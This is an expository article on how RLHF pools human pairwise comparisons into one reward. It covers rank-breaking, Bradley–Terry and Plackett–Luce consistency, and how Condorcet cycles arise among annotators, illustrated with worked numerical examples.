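# Rank-breaking and intransitive preferences when human comparisons are fitted by one reward

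## From many people's comparisons to one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers pool the comparisons and use a statistical fit to give each answer a single number, called a reward, that is higher for better answers. They then train the model to produce answers with high rewards. This assumes that the pooled comparisons put the answers in some order, but they may not. Even if each person ranks three answers consistently, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, in which case no assignment of rewards agrees with all three majorities.

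Developers rely on human comparisons when nobody can write down what makes an answer good. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether a poem is good or a piece of advice is kind. People can still say which of two poems they prefer, often long before they could write the better one. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives this as the reason for collecting preferences. RLHF is no longer the only method used after a language model's first training on raw text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it beside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. RLHF remains the main tool for style, tone and other qualities that are hard to test formally.

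### Collecting and pooling the comparisons

The standard recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these. They then sampled several responses, or candidate answers, to each of some 33,000 prompts. Annotators, who judge which of two responses is better, ranked four to nine responses at once to save time, rather than comparing one pair at a time. The researchers split each ranking into all the pairs it contains, so a ranking of four gave 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36.

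Other developers ask annotators to compare pairs directly. Some also let them grade how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work on Claude, with no option for a tie. Developers usually discard most of that detail before training and keep only which response won. According to Lambert, Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains had shrunk.

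The annotator can also be a language model. A developer gives the model the prompt, two responses and instructions for judging them, then records its judgment. Such AI judges are cheap, and many popular preference datasets now consist of their judgments. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

The reward is fitted to a long list of comparisons, each recording the prompt, the response that won and the response that lost, but not who made the comparison. For any two responses A and B, the list therefore yields one relevant quantity, the pooled preference P(A over B), which is the share of all comparisons between A and B that A wins. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach assumes annotators are interchangeable and treats conflicts between them as noise around a shared truth.

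Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That is quite high for such a loosely defined task, but they still disagreed on more than a quarter of judgments, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell lapses of attention from real differences in taste. The researchers also acknowledged that their procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves.

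### Fitting one reward

To get from pooled preferences to rewards, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r_A$ for the reward of response A. The model assumes

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Adding 5 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

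One way to motivate the formula is to assume that each response has a true worth, that annotators perceive this worth with some random error, and that they pick whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula gives their choice probabilities exactly. This model assumes that all annotators want the same thing and disagree only because their errors differ.

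To find the rewards, developers look for the ones that make the recorded comparisons most probable. That is the same as minimising the logistic loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{won}}-r_{\text{lost}})}\right),$$

where the sum runs over every comparison in the list. A comparison adds little to the loss if the winner already has the higher reward, and a good deal if it has the lower one: about 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

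Suppose 20 people compare A with B and 11 choose A. Raising A's lead, $d = r_A - r_B$, lowers the loss on those 11 comparisons and raises it on the other 9. The two effects balance at $d = \ln(11/9) \approx 0.20$, where the formula gives exactly the observed 55%. With two responses, the fit can therefore reproduce any split except a unanimous one, for which the best lead would be infinite. With three responses, each reward appears in two pairs, and one value may not fit both splits.

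In practice, the reward comes from a neural network called the reward model, rather than from a separate number stored for each response. The reward model is usually a language model refitted with a final layer that outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 with six billion parameters. The reward model can score responses that no annotator saw, which is necessary because the next step produces many of them.

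### Training the policy on the reward

The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution: for a prompt $x$, it gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The last step adjusts the policy so that its responses score well on average, while keeping it near a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this step. Averaged over prompts, the quantity to maximise is

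$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the reward model imperfectly represents human judgment, and a policy trained to maximize its score without the penalty ends up producing high-scoring responses that read badly.

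If the optimisation runs to completion, the new policy gives each response its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The earlier 11-to-9 split produced a reward gap of 0.20. With β set to 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a bare majority among the annotators strongly shifts what the model writes. Halpern and colleagues warn that an error that looks minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

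Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that skips the separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and fits it to the comparisons with the same logistic loss. Its derivation, which Lambert gives in full, starts from the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO makes the same assumption about the data.

### Twenty annotators who agree with themselves

In this example, 20 annotators compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. Each annotator has a consistent ranking with no ties. The table shows how many annotators hold each ranking and which response they choose in each pair.

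| Annotators | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 8 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 7 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| 1 | C, B, A | B | C | C |
| **All 20** | none | **A, 11 to 9** | **B, 12 to 8** | **C, 16 to 4** |

The pooled preferences are P(A over B) = 0.55, P(B over C) = 0.60 and P(C over A) = 0.80, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

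Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C, and intransitive otherwise. Each of the 20 annotators ranks the responses, so each annotator's preferences are transitive. The group's preferences are intransitive because a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, the last by the widest margin. A set of responses in which majorities prefer each to the next, and the last to the first, is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such cases in voting. To match every majority here, a reward would need $r_A > r_B$, $r_B > r_C$ and $r_C > r_A$, which would make $r_A$ greater than itself.

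A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. The example has none, since A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B. If only two of the seven annotators who rank C, A, B swapped their lower two choices, B would beat A by 11 to 9 and become the Condorcet winner. The group would then have an ordinary ranking of B, C, A.

When there are no ties, a set of responses without a Condorcet winner always contains a cycle, because every response loses to another and following the losses eventually leads back to a response already visited. But a set with a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats all of them, so the group has a clear favourite but no ranking of all four.

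Liu and colleagues also give the textbook three-way cycle, in which a third of the population holds each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so every majority is two to one. Because of this symmetry, any method that treats people alike and responses alike must rank all three responses equally, which hides the differences between methods. With margins of 11 to 9, 12 to 8 and 16 to 4, reasonable methods can give different answers, and their differences show what each gives weight to.

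Two of the 20 people chosen at random agree on a random one of the three pairs about 55% of the time, compared with the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues measured among the annotators they hired. The example therefore resembles a contested prompt more than a typical one. An average of 73% over many thousands of prompts is compatible with many contested ones, but it doesn't show how many of those contain a cycle.

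### Two things "rank-breaking" might mean

Splitting rankings into pairs is called rank-breaking. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, use the term for extracting pairwise comparisons from rankings and then giving them to a method that treats each one as independent. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) uses the term in the same way, with the example of a ranking b, a, c, d that breaks into six pairs. Rank-breaking turns the 20 rankings in the table into 60 comparisons, three from each annotator, but the resulting list doesn't show which comparisons came from the same annotator.

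Rank-breaking is different from a cycle, in which the group's preferences go round in a circle and no ranking fits them. The two are easy to confuse because "rank-breaking" can sound as if the ranking itself breaks, and because the same pipeline can involve both. Rank-breaking did not cause the cycle among the 20 annotators, since counting the three majorities directly from the full rankings gives the same results. Rank-breaking has problems of its own, which can arise even without a cycle. They depend on which pairs one extracts and on how one models whole rankings (usually with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry).

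The example leaves three questions open. The first is where cycles come from, and whether they appear in real comparison data or mainly in constructed examples. The second is what the standard fit does with a cycle. The procedure does not flag the cycle; from the 60 comparisons, it returns three rewards that look just like the rewards for a group that agrees. The third is what developers could do instead, whether by combining the comparisons under a different rule, giving up on a single number per response, or keeping track of who preferred what.

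## Splitting rankings into pairs and what is lost

Full breaking, the kind of rank-breaking described so far, records every pair that a ranking implies. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons.

One can also record fewer pairs. Adjacent breaking keeps only neighbours, so the ranking A, B, C, D, best first, gives A over B, B over C and C over D. Position-1 breaking keeps the comparisons between the winner and everything below it, position-2 breaking does the same for the runner-up, and so on. Top-2 breaking combines position-1 and position-2, which gives five of the six pairs here. These rules select pairs by their positions in the ranking, so a pair left out of one annotator's ranking can still be recorded from another's. The reason to record fewer pairs is speed. A ranking of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs but only 99 pairs of neighbours, and counting all the pairs becomes slow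 when there are many such rankings. Developers of language models ask for rankings of only a handful of responses, so they can record every pair.

### Pairs that came from one ranking

Ouyang and colleagues used full breaking for InstructGPT. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, matching the training comparisons too closely and predicting new ones worse. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so training adjusted the model to the same text eight times. The researchers then treated all the pairs from a prompt as one training example and averaged their losses. The model now had to score each response only once, and its accuracy on unseen comparisons was much better. Averaging also keeps a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four merely because it yields more pairs, an imbalance that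 Lambert points out.

The pairs split from one ranking are still correlated, but the logistic loss adds them up as if they were independent evidence. Comparing A, B and C in pairs takes three yes-or-no answers, which can come out in eight ways, but three responses can be ranked in only six. The other two patterns are cycles, one in each direction. A ranking therefore cannot contain a cycle, even if the annotator would have produced one when asked about each pair separately. With four responses, there are 64 patterns of answers and only 24 rankings.

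### The Plackett–Luce model

Whether it is safe to ignore the correlation depends on how the rankings arise. The usual assumption is the Plackett–Luce model, in which an annotator picks the best response, then the best of what remains, and continues to the end. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. For a ranking $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$, best first,

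$$P(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_{y_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{y_j}}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With more, the chance that A ranks anywhere above B is still the Bradley–Terry probability, whatever other responses are in the ranking, so it is reasonable to break rankings into pairs and fit Bradley–Terry rewards to them.

Suppose $e^r$ is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 3/6 (picking A first) times 2/3 (picking B from the remaining two), or 1/3. In 60 rankings, the expected counts are 20 of A, B, C; 10 of A, C, B; 15 of B, A, C; 5 of B, C, A; 6 of C, A, B; and 4 of C, B, A. A is above B in 36 of them, or 60%, and above C in 45, or 75%. A comes first, and so beats both rivals, in 30, or 50%. If the two pairwise results were independent, A would beat both only 45% of the time.

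Pairs that share no response are independent under the model, so the result of A against B gives no information about C against D. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this independence to get several comparisons from one query by ranking several copies of the same two items together. It adds that the gain may be an artefact of the model, since a person would be unlikely to judge each pair of copies independently.

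### Which breakings recover the rewards

An estimation method is consistent if its estimates converge on the true values as the data grow, assuming the data follow a given model, which here is Plackett–Luce. The 60 expected rankings are enough to tell which breakings could be consistent. The table gives the wins on each side for four ways of breaking them.

| Pair | True odds | All pairs | Winner against the rest | Neighbours only | First against last only |
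|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.5 | 36 to 24 (1.5) | 30 to 20 (1.5) | 26 to 19 (1.37) | 10 to 5 (2) |
| B against C | 2 | 40 to 20 (2) | 20 to 10 (2) | 25 to 14 (1.79) | 15 to 6 (2.5) |
| A against C | 3 | 45 to 15 (3) | 30 to 10 (3) | 25 to 11 (2.27) | 20 to 4 (5) |

Comparing the winner with the rest and comparing neighbours each yield 120 pairs, two from each of the 60 rankings. Winner-versus-rest pairs give the right odds for all three pairings of A, B and C, while neighbouring pairs give the wrong odds for all three. Adjacent breaking drops the comparison of A with C whenever B is ranked between them. This happens in 24 rankings, and A is ahead of C in 20 of those, so A looks weaker than it is. A Bradley–Terry fit to the adjacent pairs puts A ahead of C by 0.85, when the true gap in reward is ln 3, or 1.10. More rankings in the same proportions, even sixty million, would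 give the same estimate.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) proved the general result in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*. A breaking is consistent exactly when the odds among the pairs it keeps equal the ratio of the true weights, the condition checked in the table. Full breaking and every top-k breaking pass. Adjacent breaking passes only in the trivial case where all the responses are equally good.

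*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) identifies every breaking that gives consistent estimates. Under Plackett–Luce, a breaking that compares the response in some position with one response below it must compare it with all of them. The model fills each position by picking from the responses still available, and the odds between any two candidates for a pick depend only on their own weights. Keeping some of the pick's wins and dropping others according to where the losers ended up changes those odds.

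The same paper shows that this depends on the Gumbel noise behind Plackett–Luce. If annotators' errors instead follow a normal distribution, or any other distribution symmetric about its mean, full breaking is the only consistent choice. A developer who doesn't know the shape of the noise therefore has good reason to keep every pair, as Ouyang and colleagues did, but the formula for each pair's probability must still match the noise.

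Both papers fit the rewards by the method of moments, which balances observed wins against expected ones, whereas reward models use the logistic loss. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) extends the analysis to composite likelihoods, which multiply the probabilities of the separate pairs as though they were independent, optionally with weights. Minimizing the logistic loss on broken rankings maximizes one such likelihood. Consistency under Plackett–Luce still requires all the pairs from one position to have the same weight, though different positions may have different weights. One may also weight particular pairs of responses, provided that a pair's weight is the same whichever response wins and the weighted pairs link all the responses together.

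If Plackett–Luce holds, full breaking with the logistic loss recovers the true rewards, but less efficiently than fitting the whole rankings. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both methods for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the response. Both estimates converge, but the one from whole rankings has the smaller variance when the data are plentiful. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a 2026 paper on training simulated agents from rankings, similarly notes that breaking keeps the data but loses the joint structure of the ranking.

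### When the rankings do not follow the model

These theorems guarantee nothing when Plackett–Luce is false. Zhao and Xia give a small example that shows this, although they use it only to illustrate the calculation. Two annotators rank three responses in opposite orders, A, B, C and C, B, A. Full breaking with equal weights gives every pair one win each way, so all three rewards are equal. Zhao and Xia instead give comparisons with the first-placed response a weight of 1/3 and the comparison between second and third a weight of 1/2, which their theorem allows. B then comes out ahead of both others by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, even though neither annotator put it first, because its one win in each ranking has a weight of 1/2 and its one loss has a weight of 1/3.

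The 20 annotators of the running example show something similar. If we keep only the comparisons with each annotator's first choice, B beats A by 8 to 4, C beats A by 8 to 4, and B and C tie at 8. This breaking can never produce a cycle, because it amounts to counting first choices. If we keep only the comparisons between second and third choices, A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 4 to 0 and C beats A by 8 to 0, which is a nearly unanimous cycle. Together, the two sets give the original totals of 11 to 9 for A over B, 12 to 8 for B over C and 16 to 4 for C over A. Both breakings are consistent under Plackett–Luce, so rankings from that model would give the same odds either way, apart from chance. With many more annotators in the same proportions, the mismatch would rule the model out. Nobody can run this check once the pairs are merged into one list without their ranking positions.

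Real rankings can also depart from the Plackett–Luce model. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues tested their methods on a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. On synthetic data from Plackett–Luce, full breaking was about as accurate as fitting the whole rankings. On the sushi data, it did worse at reproducing the whole-ranking fit, which the researchers attributed mainly to Plackett–Luce being a poor model of those preferences. When the model is wrong, two methods that are both consistent under it may converge to different answers.

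### Partial rankings need unequal weights

Annotators sometimes give only a partial ranking. They may name a favourite and leave the rest unordered, or sort responses into good, middling and bad. Under Plackett–Luce, extracting every pair that a ranking implies and weighting them all equally is sound for complete rankings but can fail for partial ones.

Suppose each annotator in the 60 rankings above reports only the worst response. C is last in 35, B in 16 and A in 9. Each report implies two pairs, since both other responses beat the one named. A then beats C by 35 to 9, which gives odds of 3.9 instead of the true 3, and beats B by 16 to 9, which gives 1.8 instead of 1.5. If the annotators had named the best response instead, the odds would have been correct, as the table's column for the winner shows. The difference arises because Plackett–Luce builds a ranking from the top, so which response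 comes last depends on several picks.

Khetan and Oh gave a remedy for partial rankings in general. The method first identifies separators, which are items that the annotator has placed relative to every other item, with at least one below. Suppose there are six items, where a beats everything, b beats c, both c and d beat e, and e beats f. This implies 13 pairs. The separators are a, which has five items below it, and e, which has one. The method keeps the six pairs in which a separator beats something below it and gives the other seven a weight of zero, even though the annotator asserted them. All the pairs from one separator must have equal weight.

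Consistency does not determine how to weight the separators relative to one another. Khetan and Oh used their error bound to derive a weight of $1/(\kappa - p)$ for each victory of a separator in position $p$ among $\kappa$ items. In the example, each of a's five victories counts 1/5 and e's single victory counts 1. A separator in position $p$ has $\kappa - p$ items below it, so every separator contributes the same total weight.

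In simulations with 1,024 items, where each person saw 128 items and the data had 8 separators at random positions, this weighted method's error kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of people. Fitting the same number of randomly chosen pairs with equal weights was inconsistent, but it could have a smaller error when there was little data because its estimates varied less. When people ranked only their top few items, the weighted method matched the fit to whole rankings.

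Breaking rankings into pairs can be worth some loss of accuracy because it saves computation. If a person reveals only which item is in tenth place, the exact likelihood has to sum over all 362,880 orders of the nine items above it. Breaking avoids that sum, but under Khetan and Oh's bounds the error can be up to about ten times the theoretical minimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhao and Xia found a less severe trade-off between speed and accuracy for complete rankings of ten items. They compared three methods and found that, with many rankings, Khetan and Oh's was the fastest and least accurate, and a method using the whole ranking was the slowest and most accurate. Zhao and Xia's own method, which gives more weight to closely matched pairs, fell between them.

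### Ranking without a formula

All of these methods need a formula that links rewards to probabilities. Zhang and Chen (2025) avoid this in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* with a maximum score estimator, which searches for the order that agrees with as many of the annotators' pairwise judgments as possible. It returns only an order, without rewards or any estimate of how far apart the items are. Finding the best order is computationally hard in general, so they use an approximate search, which did well in simulations where annotators differed strongly.

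The method does not use the formula, but Zhang and Chen still assume that there is one correct order and that every annotator, on every pair, is more likely to agree with it than to disagree. Annotators may differ in how reliably they follow the order, from nearly random to nearly certain. The 20 annotators violate this assumption under any order. Given their rankings, the method would return B, C, A, which agrees with 37 of the 60 pairs, and would treat the other 23 as errors.

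### Who said what

The 60 pairs from the 20 rankings contain 11 wins for A over B, 12 for B over C and 16 for C over A. Twenty different people with no settled view of these responses could produce the same expected counts. This happens if each person compares all three pairs, picking A over B with probability 0.55, B over C with probability 0.60 and C over A with probability 0.80, and every answer is independent of the others.

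Everyone in the first group has a ranking, but they disagree about which is right, while people in the second group all have the same tendencies and no ranking. The chance that a person in the second group gives answers that form a cycle is 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.80 in one direction plus 0.45 × 0.40 × 0.20 in the other, or 30%. About six of the 20 would therefore contradict themselves, compared with none of the 20 in the first group. Anyone who had kept each person's three answers together could see this difference, but it is lost in a list of 60 pairs that doesn't record who gave each answer.

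More data of the same kind would not help. If each comparison comes from a different person, drawn from a large population with the first group's mix of rankings, each answer to "A or B?" is A with probability 0.55, independently of the others. The second group's answers follow the same probability distribution, so no statistical method can tell the two lists apart.

Another population fits the same figures for A and B. Suppose 2 people in 20 prefer A and the other 18 have no preference, but the form requires a choice, so they toss a coin. On average A wins 2 + 9 = 11 times. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices determine only the average leaning on a question, not how much of the disagreement lasts or how many people were indifferent. A developer needs to know these things to decide what to do next. Averaging the answers makes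 sense if people answer at random, while fitting different rewards to different people makes sense if they hold settled opposing views. If most are indifferent, it may be best to ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues also show that when two such explanations produce the same anonymous data, any test to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

They also work out that asking the same person the same question twice would tell the two groups apart. In either group, two different people disagree about A and B 49.5% of the time. But a person from the first group never changes their answer, while one from the second changes it 49.5% of the time. The gap between the disagreement rate across people and the rate within one person measures exactly how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Letting people abstain or declare a tie reveals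 who is indifferent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise reports that pairwise labels can mix up groups with different preferences, and cites proposals for richer feedback.

Splitting rankings into pairs removes the link between answers from the same person, though it does not create the disagreement between annotators. Tests that distinguish group cycles from individual ones need this link, as do methods that use several comparisons per person to recover types of annotator. Processing a prompt's pairs together, as Ouyang and colleagues did, does not restore the link, because the loss only adds the pairs up. Fitting whole rankings with Plackett–Luce does not restore it either, because that model still assumes one set of rewards for everybody. Recording an annotator's identity next to each pair would preserve the link with almost no extra effort.

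Even then, some questions would need new data. If each of the 20 people drew one of the four rankings at random, with chances of 4, 8, 7 and 1 in 20, their rankings would on average look just like the originals. Each would still have a name attached and contain no contradictions. We would have to ask people to rank the responses again to learn whether they hold those views or picked them just that once.

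## How pooled comparisons come to form cycles

A cycle in pooled comparisons can have several causes, which call for different remedies. People with settled but opposing rankings can produce one, as the 20 annotators do. Other possible causes are a single person judging different pairs by different standards, a developer sending different pairs to different people, and chance.

When there are no ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so it is enough to study those. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Liu and colleagues use this argument to prove the result for longer cycles of any length.

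### Consistent annotators who disagree

Among the 20 annotators, the majority for A over B consists of the 4 who rank A, B, C and the 7 who rank C, A, B. The majority for B over C consists of the same 4 and the 8 who rank B, C, A. Only those 4 belong to both majorities, and only they prefer A to C.

Two majorities of the same group always overlap, but the overlap can be small. If a share $p$ of the group prefers A to B and a share $q$ prefers B to C, then at least $p + q - 1$ holds both views and, being consistent, prefers A to C. With shares of 55% and 60%, that minimum is 15%, so as many as 85% could prefer C to A. If both shares were above 75%, more than half the group would hold both views, and C could not beat A.

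### One annotator with several standards

Suppose an annotator picks the more accurate of two responses if their accuracy differs by at least 2 points out of 10, and otherwise picks the friendlier one. A scores 6 for accuracy and 9 for friendliness, B scores 7 and 8, and C scores 8 and 7. The annotator prefers A to B and B to C because the accuracy gaps are small and the first response in each pair is friendlier. But the accuracy gap between A and C is 2 points, so the annotator prefers C to A, which completes a cycle. Ignoring small differences in accuracy is reasonable, but here two small differences add up to one that the annotator does not ignore. Asking again would not remove the cycle, because the rule gives the same three answers every time. Psychologists have disputed since the 1960s how often people choose like this.

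A person can also appear to have cyclic preferences while being consistent at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who repeatedly asks an adviser to choose between two of three meeting places. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Distance ranks the three places on any one day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines the days. An annotator whose standards change between sessions is, statistically, like several consistent annotators.

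### Different pairs, different judges

Suppose all the annotators agree that A is the most accurate response, followed by B and then C. They also agree that C is the most concise, followed by B and then A. The developer asks them to choose the more accurate response when comparing A with B and B with C, but the more concise one when comparing C with A. They then unanimously choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Using either criterion for all three pairs would have given an ordinary ranking. A cycle can also form if specialists label two of the pairs and general readers label the third.

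In this example, the developer could avoid the cycle by giving one set of instructions to half the annotators of every pair and the other set to the other half. The votes on every pair would then split evenly, which at least reflects the conflict between accuracy and concision.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, deliberately built cycles out of criteria. They made four sets of cyclic comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback on language models' responses. In one set, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The sets were built to test a model that can represent cycles, so they illustrate how criteria can conflict but not how often cycles arise naturally.

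### Too few labels

Chance can produce a cycle even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Suppose P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both 0.60. The model then fixes P(A over C) at about 0.69, because the odds multiply: 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69. If one annotator labels each pair, independently of the others, the labels can form a cycle in either direction:

$$0.60 \times 0.60 \times 0.31 + 0.40 \times 0.40 \times 0.69 \approx 0.22.$$

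About 22% of such triples will look cyclic, even though the rewards behind them are ordered. The majorities form a cycle about 12% of the time with nine labels per pair, and about 4% of the time with 25. For pooled preferences like those of the 20 annotators, however, more labels make the cycle more certain.

The two products in the formula are both about 0.11. Under Bradley–Terry they are equal for any three responses, so cycles due to chance should go in each direction equally often. In the previous section, the pooled preferences of the 20 annotators gave a 30% chance of a cycle from single independent labels. The cycle from A to B to C and back accounts for 26.4 percentage points of that, and its reverse for only 3.6. A developer who labels the same three responses many times could therefore use a clear imbalance between the two directions as evidence against Bradley–Terry.

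Under Bradley–Terry, labeling each of three pairs once produces a cycle with probability at most 25%, reached when all three responses are equally good. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) derives limits for more general ways of choosing. If the person draws a fresh value for each option at every comparison, independently of the other option's value, the limit is 8/27, or 29.6%. If the person draws a whole ranking from a fixed mixture for each comparison, the limit is 1/3, reached when the three rankings in the textbook cycle are equally likely.

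The 20 annotators' 30% is just above the first limit, so no model in which each response has its own independent noise can reproduce their comparisons exactly. This holds even if another distribution replaces the Gumbel noise behind Bradley–Terry, or if some responses are noisier than others.

### A test for three responses

If one group of consistent annotators judges all three pairs, the pooled preferences must satisfy

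$$1 \le P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

Rubinstein and Segal prove this by noting that any ranking of the three responses agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the average number of agreements must lie between 1 and 2. In the running example, 19 annotators agree with two of the statements and the one who ranks C, B, A agrees with one. The average is 39/20, or 1.95, which equals the sum of the three shares, 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.80. The example passes the test because this sum is between 1 and 2.

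A sum above 2 would prove that no single mixture of consistent rankings could have produced all three numbers. A sum below 1 would prove the same, with the cycle running the other way. In both cases, either some annotators are inconsistent, like the one who ignores small differences in accuracy, or the mix of people or instructions changed between pairs, and we cannot tell which from the sum alone.

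This reasoning applies to the true probabilities, but a developer has only observed shares. With one label per pair, each share is 0 or 1, so every cycle gives a sum of 3 or 0, including cycles that arise by chance under Bradley–Terry. The test is informative only when each pair has enough labels for a statistical test to rule out chance. Regenwetter and colleagues add that pairs near an even split are especially likely to produce spurious majority cycles in small samples, and that forcing people to choose between options they find equally good leads to such splits.

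A sum within the range proves much less. Regenwetter and colleagues note that for up to five options, some mixture of rankings fits the pooled preferences whenever every triple passes the test. With six or more options, such a mixture may not exist even if every triple passes. Where one does exist, it may not be what produced the data. The 20 people with no settled views from the previous section have the same expected sum of 1.95, although about six of them would contradict themselves. Or suppose a third of the annotators always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, while the rest toss coins. Each of the three shares is then 2/3 and the sum is exactly 2, so the data pass although a third of the annotators have cyclic preferences.

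Choices can also fail the test without containing a majority cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities give the ranking A, B, C, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. If this adviser ranked the places consistently on each occasion, A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time. A search for cycles would miss this inconsistency, just as the sum test would miss the cycle among the 20 annotators.

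### How likely cycles are in theory

The classical calculation assumes an "impartial culture", in which each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three alternatives and a very large number of voters, a Condorcet winner exists 91.2% of the time, and majority preferences form a cycle the other 8.8% (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018, *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*). A Condorcet winner exists only 51.1% of the time with ten alternatives and 25.5% with 27.

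Under this assumption, the whole population is exactly tied on every pair, and majorities arise only by chance in which voters are sampled. With 10,000 voters, the split on a given pair is usually within one percentage point of even. Hazła and colleagues also proved that if all three pairwise votes are nearly tied even by this standard, their outcomes behave like independent coin tosses, and the chance of a cycle rises to 25%.

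Liu and colleagues drew whole populations at random rather than each person's ranking, treating every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses as equally likely. About 6% of these populations had cyclic majority preferences. The margins in such a cycle need not be tiny, so it can persist however many people one asks. But the 6% is a share of conceivable populations, and nothing suggests that real populations are spread evenly over them.

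Both assumptions ignore what people have in common. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) describes impartial culture as highly unrealistic and cites simulations that used a spatial model of preferences common in political science. Among 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases when there were three alternatives and in 59% when there were 50. Shared structure made cycles rarer, but they still became more common as alternatives were added.

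Liu and colleagues proved that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses $n$ grows. For a fixed number of annotators, three or more, the probability that their majority preferences contain a cycle is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$, for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

The proof divides the $n$ responses into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture, three annotators form a cycle over each group with probability 1/18, independently of the other groups. The chance that no group has a cycle is therefore $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$, where the exponent is the number of complete groups. The probability of a cycle is thus at least 16% for 9 responses, 44% for 30 and 90% for 120. The true probabilities are higher because the calculation leaves out triples that combine responses from different groups.

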